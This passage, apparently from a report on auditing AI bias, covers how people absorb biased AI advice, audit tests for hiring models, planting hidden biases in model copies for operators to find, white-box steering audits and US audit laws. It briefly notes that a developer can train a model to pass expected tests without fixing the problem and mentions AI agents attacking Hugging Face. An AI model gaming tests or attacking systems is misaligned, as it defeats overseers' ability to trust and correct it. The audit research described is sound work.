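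Warnings did not reduce the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says the team told people before and after writing that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". Science News describes a milder warning, similar to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. The difference matters because a general notice doesn't tell people which bias to correct for. If they knew that the assistant opposed the death penalty, they could look for arguments on the other side.

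*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why even careful writers shift. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant offered. A writer who rejects every weak argument for abolishing the death penalty may still finish with three good arguments for abolition and none against.

Telling people about a bias after they have made a decision also seems to change little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who had chosen a book read a debriefing message and could then keep the book or trade it for a cash bonus. The share who kept it fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. Many may have kept the book because they liked it, so the small drop doesn't prove that the persuasion outlasted the disclosure.

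Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a more specific warning. Each of their 2,610 participants talked about a real quarrel with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner gave the same warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

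The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of the answers. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and their impression of its objectivity by 0.11. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08, and their willingness to repair the quarrel rose by 0.06, but neither change was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels change what people think of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them.

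The evidence that the labels do not reduce the influence is not very strong. A fall of 0.08 is only slightly smaller than the 0.11 that counted as a real effect on objectivity. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. The warning about agreement did not meet this standard, because the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right and 0.17 in their willingness to repair the quarrel. The longer warning met it only for repairing the quarrel. The labels may therefore have helped a little, though a large benefit is unlikely.

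Neither warning changed how much people felt understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot may influence people through those feelings. If so, the result may not carry over to hiring, because a numerical score might be easier for a recruiter to discount than sympathy is for a chatbot user.

### Recruiters with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates' CVs for quality, so a participant's three choices showed which group they favoured.

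For well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time without AI recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI moderately favoured White or non-White candidates, participants favoured White candidates 75% and 25% of the time respectively, almost the same as the AI's own rates of about 74% and 26%.

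Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates than when they saw no recommendations. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) takes this remaining influence to mean that awareness of a bias, if people have it, is not strong enough to cancel the bias's effect.

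The experiment can't establish that much. The researchers did not tell participants about the bias, and their questions about the AI covered its quality and importance. Because the candidates were equally good, anyone with no reason to suspect a recommendation could sensibly use it to break the tie. The participants came from an online panel, and professional recruiters might have behaved differently.

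In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. A log of their frequent overrides would have looked like active supervision, but they were not picking out the discriminatory advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

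Some of the professionals may not have been trying to prevent it. According to the European Commission's summary, participants in later interviews put their company's interests before fairness, and the interviews showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI. The bookkeeping company could tell its recruiters about the gap and see no change, because they think their job is to fill the post quickly.

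### Seeing how a model works

A recruiter who could see how a model reached its score might better judge when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested this idea. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions.

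The formula ignored the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added 3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 had enough information to spot the mistake, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who could not see how the formula worked. The researchers found the same thing in a second experiment with prices scaled down by a factor of ten.

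Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the prediction more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference.

The researchers could see how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms. They used this to predict which flats it would overprice and to choose their test cases. The same information did not help people who were pricing one flat after another. The company could divide the work similarly, with an analyst running the two-name check described earlier and recruiters seeing an alert only where the name decides the result. An alert that reads "This applicant scores 68 with her own name and 72 with a northern one" is easier to act on than a notice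 that the model tends to favour northerners.

### What has helped people overrule a model

Forming a view before seeing the model's answer seems to help. In the third experiment with flats, participants estimated every price before they learned about the formula. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as the other participants, although the researchers had also changed other details of the experiment. Naaman similarly asks AI for writing help only after he has written down his own thoughts.

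In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made some people decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong recommendations less often than people who received an explanation with each recommendation. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a company that chose hiring software based on recruiters' preferences might reject the better design.

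Explanations have had mixed results. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. They also cite a finding that explanations are more valuable for difficult tasks. One plausible reason is that an explanation helps most when checking it takes less work than doing the task. A recruiter, for example, can check a claim that an applicant lacks a bookkeeping certificate much more easily than a claim that the applicant "seems a weaker fit".

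The evidence that training helps is weak. Half of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test, which companies use in unconscious-bias training, measures how quickly people connect a group with an idea, in this case race with social status. For well-paid jobs, taking it first raised the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates by about 13%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the effect depended on the status of the job, not on what the AI recommended. The test may have changed people's own preferences without weakening the AI's influence.

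Experience with a decision-support system can make people reject more of its advice without making them better at recognizing which advice is wrong. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes a study in which clinicians choosing psychiatric treatments followed recommendations less often if they were more familiar with such systems, regardless of whether the recommendations were right. The review also describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, although these had up to twice the error rate. A warning about the four-point gap could likewise make recruiters ignore the score, and the company would then have to find out whether the recruiters' own choices were any fairer.

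According to Barot, people follow an algorithm more closely when they have very little time. They may also follow it when disagreeing looks risky, because they would have to answer for a wrong override. The company could give recruiters time for the cases that carry an alert and make clear that it will not blame them for a reasonable override.

### Feeling in control

People can also feel that they control a system when they do not. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with settings that supposedly changed which posts appeared. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their choices, they often blamed themselves.

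Such a setting is hard to check by eye, because nobody knows what the feed would have contained otherwise. A "fairness" slider in a screening tool would have the same problem. Recruiters might move it to the maximum and feel reassured by a list of candidates that would have looked much the same anyway. Asking recruiters whether they are satisfied would not show whether the slider works, but the company can test it by scoring the same pairs of CVs at both ends of the scale.

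Disclosure can also affect the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly, from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were high. The advisers who benefited from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

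Disclosure can leave the listener worse off, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an adviser inflates a suggestion by $4 and the listener takes off $1 out of general caution, so the error is $3. After disclosure, the adviser inflates it by $8 and the listener, now more sceptical, takes off $3, so the error grows to $5. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate partly to offset the discount they expect, and partly because they feel exaggeration is acceptable once the listener has been warned.

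The comparison with advisers applies to the organisations around a language model, since the model itself does not feel entitled to mislead anyone. A developer that has disclosed a bias may feel less pressure to remove it, and a company that has told its recruiters about the gap may blame them for any remaining unfairness. This is conjecture, since the advisers in the experiment were individuals with money at stake. Disclosure can also have the opposite effect. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Requiring vendors to publish the gap might similarly lead them to close it before selling the tool, if they could.

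### Correcting a known bias by procedure

Some biases have a correction that does not depend on anyone's judgment. Models that compare two answers often favour one position, for example the answer they read first. An operator can have the model judge both orders and average the results. Let q be the lead that answer A deserves over answer B in the model's judgment, and b the bonus for coming first:

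A's lead when A comes first: q + b

A's lead when A comes second: q − b

average: q

If A leads by 2 points when it comes first and trails by 1 when it comes second, its average lead is 0.5 and the bonus for coming first is 1.5. The operator can take this average without knowing the size of the bonus, or even which position the model favours. Jev's rates for choosing the larger reduction in harm were 99.6% in one order and 65.6% in the other. Their average, 82.6%, does not depend on the order of the options.

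Averaging the results from both orders assumes that the bonus for position is the same in each. If a model always chooses the first answer, averaging produces a tie every time and doesn't show which answer is better. A stricter version counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and sends the other cases to a person. Neither version removes a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

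The company can apply the same idea to names by averaging each CV's two scores. This is more accurate than telling recruiters to add four points for southerners, because four points is only the average gap. A southern name might make no difference to one applicant's score and lower another's by twelve points, and scoring both versions corrects each by the right amount. If a CV scores 71 with a northern name and 67 with a southern one, the applicant gets 69 whatever her name is. But 69 is below the cut-off of 70, so northerners who used to pass narrowly would now fail, and the company would have to decide whether to lower the cut-off.

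Averaging does not remove bias caused by a southern college or sports club, because both versions mention it. Averaging also has to be automatic for every applicant, because if recruiters request the second score only when they suspect a problem, the correction again depends on their noticing the bias.

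## What an audit would have to show

A company that averages each CV's two scores, edits its model or briefs its recruiters may tell applicants that it has the bias under control. An auditor can split that assurance into six claims and set a test for each that the company could fail.

| Claim | Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the bias predicts behaviour on new inputs | Write new pairs, including some where a rival name predicts a different result | The rival name predicts the results equally well or better |
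| The operator's lever moves the tendency more than a comparison condition does | Run the same pairs with the real correction and with a sham one, such as an irrelevant sentence or a random edit of equal size | The sham closes the gap about as much |
| The change holds in realistic use | Repeat the test with the full system prompt, real documents and the real cut-off | The gap exceeds the limit |
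| Other behaviour stays within stated limits | Compare acceptance rates, reactions to missing qualifications and gaps between other groups, before and after | Any of them passes its limit |
| The change survives a model update | Run the pairs on the new version before anyone relies on it | The gap exceeds the limit again |
| The operator can make the change in time, with the access it really has | Have the operator's own staff make the correction while the auditor keeps time | They miss the deadline or need access that they lack |

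Suppose the company that screens bookkeepers says its model marks down southerners. The model might instead be marking down unfamiliar names, because southern names were rarer in its training data. The auditor can test this with rare northern names. If those names also lower scores by four points, the company has misidentified the bias, and applicants with foreign names are probably losing points as well.

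The auditor should record every limit before testing, because a company that sets its limits afterwards can choose ones it has already met. Checking the limit on side effects requires counting the decisions that the correction made wrong as well as those it fixed.

How soon a correction must arrive depends on the work. If the next hiring round starts in three weeks, a correction that needs a retrained model will probably fail the last test, even if the developer eventually supplies one. Operators who used GPT-5.5 were in this position with the goblins.

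### An invented audit of a hiring tool

Suppose another company runs a model with public weights on its own machines to decide whether each applicant gets an interview, and the model is biased towards northerners. The company edits the model's activations to remove the bias, and sets a limit of two percentage points on any that remains. An auditor then tests the model on 1,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in their names.

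| Condition | Pairs where only the northerner was accepted | Pairs where only the southerner was accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 110 | 30 | 8 |
| After the correction | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| After a random edit of equal size | 105 | 35 | 7 |
| After the correction, with details about the company in the prompt | 90 | 40 | 5 |

The gap is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs. If b and c are the counts and n is the number of pairs, the uncertainty in the gap (its standard error) is:

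√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

After the correction, the standard error is √(80 − 0.1) / 1,000, or about 0.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gap, so it runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 points. The auditor can conclude that the gap is much smaller than before, but not that it is below two points. Showing the latter would take about 3,100 pairs with the same pattern of results.

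The random edit narrowed the gap by one point and the real edit narrowed it by seven, so the improvement seems to come from what the company edited rather than from disturbing the model in general. But a single random edit is a weak comparison, because another might have narrowed the gap by four points. The auditor could run 19 random edits. If the real edit were no better than a random one, it would have a one in twenty chance of narrowing the gap more than all 19.

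The gap is five points (interval 2.8 to 7.2) when the prompt includes the company's details. The whole interval is above the limit, so the claim that the company controls this bias in realistic use fails. Karvonen and Marks found the same pattern with anti-bias instructions.

The auditor cannot yet tell whether the edit does anything in realistic use, because the auditor has not measured the unedited model with the same details. If the unedited model's gap were 12 points, the edit would be removing seven of them, but if it were five, the edit would be removing none. The auditor needs this fifth measurement to tell the company whether to strengthen the edit or look for a different one.

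Even in the simple test, the name still determines the result in 80 of the 1,000 pairs, down from 140, although these cases favor each group almost equally often.

The company can therefore claim that its edit reduced the gap from eight points to about one on applications without company details, but not yet that the tool treats northerners and southerners equally. The four measurements also don't cover side effects, updates or how long the correction took.

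If the company adjusts its edit and tries again, the auditor should use new pairs. A company that keeps adjusting until it passes on the same 1,000 pairs may have found an edit that works only on them.

### Planting a bias for the operator to find

The audit so far tests one bias that the operator already knew about. In a stronger test, the auditor would plant a bias in a copy of the model without telling the operator what it is, and the operator would have to find and remove it with its ordinary staff and tools.

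Parts of this test exist. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models for *AuditBench*, and Arcuschin and colleagues wrote hidden biases into a system prompt, but neither experiment required anyone to remove them. The full test is therefore extrapolated from existing research designs, and its value in practice is unproven.

The auditor could prepare ten copies of the model, train a different bias into each of six, and leave four unchanged. The operator would not know which copies were biased or what the biases were, and would have the same access and time as in its normal work. For each copy, it would have to name a bias and correct it, or report that it had found none. The unchanged copies are needed because an operator that reports a bias in every model would flag all six biased copies, but would also "correct" four that had no planted bias.

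The auditor would then test the corrected copies on pairs that the operator had never seen. With a planted bias, the auditor could also compare each copy with the original model from before the planting, which is impossible with a natural bias. Suppose the original accepts 50% of both groups, and the planted bias lowers the rate for southerners to 42%. One operator's correction restores 50% for both groups, while another's brings both down to 42%. Both corrections close the gap, but only the first restores the original behaviour. The auditor would still have to measure the original's own biases first, so as not to blame the operator for leaving them in place.

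An auditor who can't retrain a rented model could instead add a hidden, biased instruction to every request, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This is cheaper but less informative, because the operator may find it easier to cancel an instruction with another instruction than to cancel a bias from training.

Passing the audit would show that the operator can find and remove biases like the planted ones. Natural biases may be harder to find, so the auditor should plant biases in several ways and include some indirect ones, such as a bias against certain sports clubs. If the operator fails because it found the biases but could not remove them, it needs better ways to correct the model, and more monitoring would not help.

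### An audit that works on the activations

Paired tests show only how a model reacts to differences written into the text. They are black-box tests, because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) left the text unchanged and varied how strongly the model's activations indicated a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person.

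The researchers first found a direction for gender in each model, using sentences about stereotypically masculine and feminine traits. For each sentence, they measured how much more probability the model gave to one gender than to the other. To compute the direction, they subtracted the average activations for neutral sentences and gave the most weight to the most strongly gendered sentences. For race, they used texts in African American and mainstream American English.

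The researchers then took a test case, such as a loan application, and deleted explicit mentions of gender. While the model processed the case, they changed its activations h to:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is the case's position along it, measured from the neutral point. Subtracting ρv̂ moves each case to the neutral point, and adding λv then moves it towards one group or the other. The vector v is the same direction, scaled so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover what the researchers regard as the model's valid range. This scaling should make the pushes more realistic than the strongest ones in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment.

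They repeated this for 11 values of λ and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. If the share of applicants rated as bad credit risks fell steadily from 35% at λ = −1 to 25% at λ = 1, the score would be −5 percentage points. The model passes if its score is within a preset distance of zero.

Llama-3.1-8B seemed nearly fair in the ordinary test on 1,000 loan applications, where changing the stated gender from male to female lowered the share of bad ratings by 0.7 points. The sensitivity score was −5.1, which suggested a much stronger preference for women. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. When the names belonged almost exclusively to one sex, the share of bad ratings was 4.3 points lower for women than for men. For a model trained on financial texts, the ordinary test suggested a 1.1-point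 bias against women, but the sensitivity score and the names both showed a bias in their favour.

The white-box audit detected a reliance on implied gender that the ordinary test had missed, but a better set of pairs detected it too. When the researchers added names with up to a tenth of their bearers from the other sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the names revealed less bias than the stated gender did. The white-box audit seems most useful for telling an auditor where to look. Ordinary pairs can then show how much the bias matters for real applicants.

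It is hard to tell from its scores how large a bias is. A score gives the change for one unit of λ, which is half the full range from −1 to 1, and the scaling differs between directions. This was a problem in another task, where models decided whether to convict a defendant after reading something the defendant had said. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the score for race was 19.7 points towards convicting Black defendants, but only 4.6 when the researchers computed the direction from a different set of texts. They attribute the difference to the layers they used and the scaling. Both scores indicate a bias against Black defendants, but an operator who had to keep the gap below ten points wouldn't know whether the model passed.

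The ordinary tests gave more sharply conflicting results. Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream English, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, it convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often. A model could plausibly penalise a dialect and favour a stated race, in which case each test is accurate for the kind of input it uses. An auditor would have to know which kind the model will receive in use.

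Cyberey and colleagues also checked for side effects by measuring the share of the variation in the model's ratings that each other input explains by itself. In the loan task, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. Credit history and length of employment therefore counted for about as much as before. The method also gave low scores on university admissions and medical questions, where the ordinary tests had found little bias, so it doesn't find bias everywhere. However, the researchers don't report steering by the same amount along random directions, so part of a score may come from an effect that changing the activations in any direction would have.

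### What New York City's hiring law measures

Few laws require anything like the six tests. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes closest to the company's problem. It requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit and publish the results. These audits measure only disparate impact (differences in outcomes between groups), and only for race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

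The usual measure of disparate impact divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.9. Like the gap in the company's log, this ratio can't show by itself whether the tool is biased. Local Law 144 requires measurement but not a paired test. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to correct anything or prove that a correction worked, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

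Many employers have not published even a measurement of bias. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* later examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

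The city has not checked well either. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead employers to publish more ratios, but they could still leave the biases in place.

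### The Illinois and California audit laws

The newer state laws cover the developers of the largest models. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first one to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires yearly audits from 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

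Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A bias in hiring falls far outside this definition.

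The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. It must describe and explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, and set out the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audits mainly check procedure. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The framework has to explain how the developer applies safety measures and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness, so the Act does require measurement and correction of a kind. But the auditor does not have to test whether a measure worked. A developer would have to show that it had retested after every correction only if its framework promised this.

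California's governor signed two audit bills on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that bill as creating a voluntary system in which the state approves independent organisations to assess AI models. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help to identify safety standards, which could one day include proof that a correction held up in realistic use. The law doesn't oblige any developer to be assessed.

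The other bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors by creating a state registry with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement about how the audit was conducted, according to CalMatters. This may make audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't specify what they should measure. Neither California law requires a developer to correct a bias or prove that a correction worked.

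### How much access auditors need

Auditors and developers also disagree about how much of a model an auditor should be able to inspect. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need a model's weights and activations, and information about how the developer trained and deployed it. With these, an auditor can search for failures more widely than by sending prompts alone, and look for their causes.

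Cyberey and colleagues agree, and see their method as a practical way to use that access. They add that a developer can train a model to do well on expected tests without fixing the underlying problem, but that it is harder to prepare for an auditor who can change activations. They also cite a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, in which altering a model's activations or weights helped predict how badly the model would fail when attacked with prompts.

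Some later results count against Casper's argument. In *AuditBench*, the tools most useful to the investigator needed only text, and Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations did not improve predictions of behaviour. These studies suggest that auditors with full access would not automatically find more, but they don't refute the argument, since access to weights also permits retraining and better methods may appear.

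Developers have reasons to limit access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so a leak could give a competitor the model or let criminals remove its safeguards. Under the Illinois Act, auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents. But to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict what they copy, note down or take away. The Act's description of this access doesn't specifically mention weights or activations, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether checking compliance requires them.

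Auditing on the developer's premises could settle part of the dispute. An auditor could bring the texts and code for a white-box test, run the test on the developer's machines and leave with only the scores. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the model on those machines was the one customers use.

An auditor may not need the model's weights to test a claim of control over a hiring bias. Every test on the list can run on text alone except the comparison with a random internal edit, and an operator that corrects its model by instruction can use an irrelevant instruction as the sham. The auditor does need the operator's real system prompt, a model version that stays the same during the audit, and enough requests, which came to 8,000 for the four measurements in the invented audit.

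Developers can also influence auditors by giving them free credits, because requests to a large model can be expensive. When METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to a news report that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted. The Illinois Act lets developers pay their auditors but forbids making the payment depend on the result. An auditor who relies on free credits could still run out of them before reaching the realistic tests.
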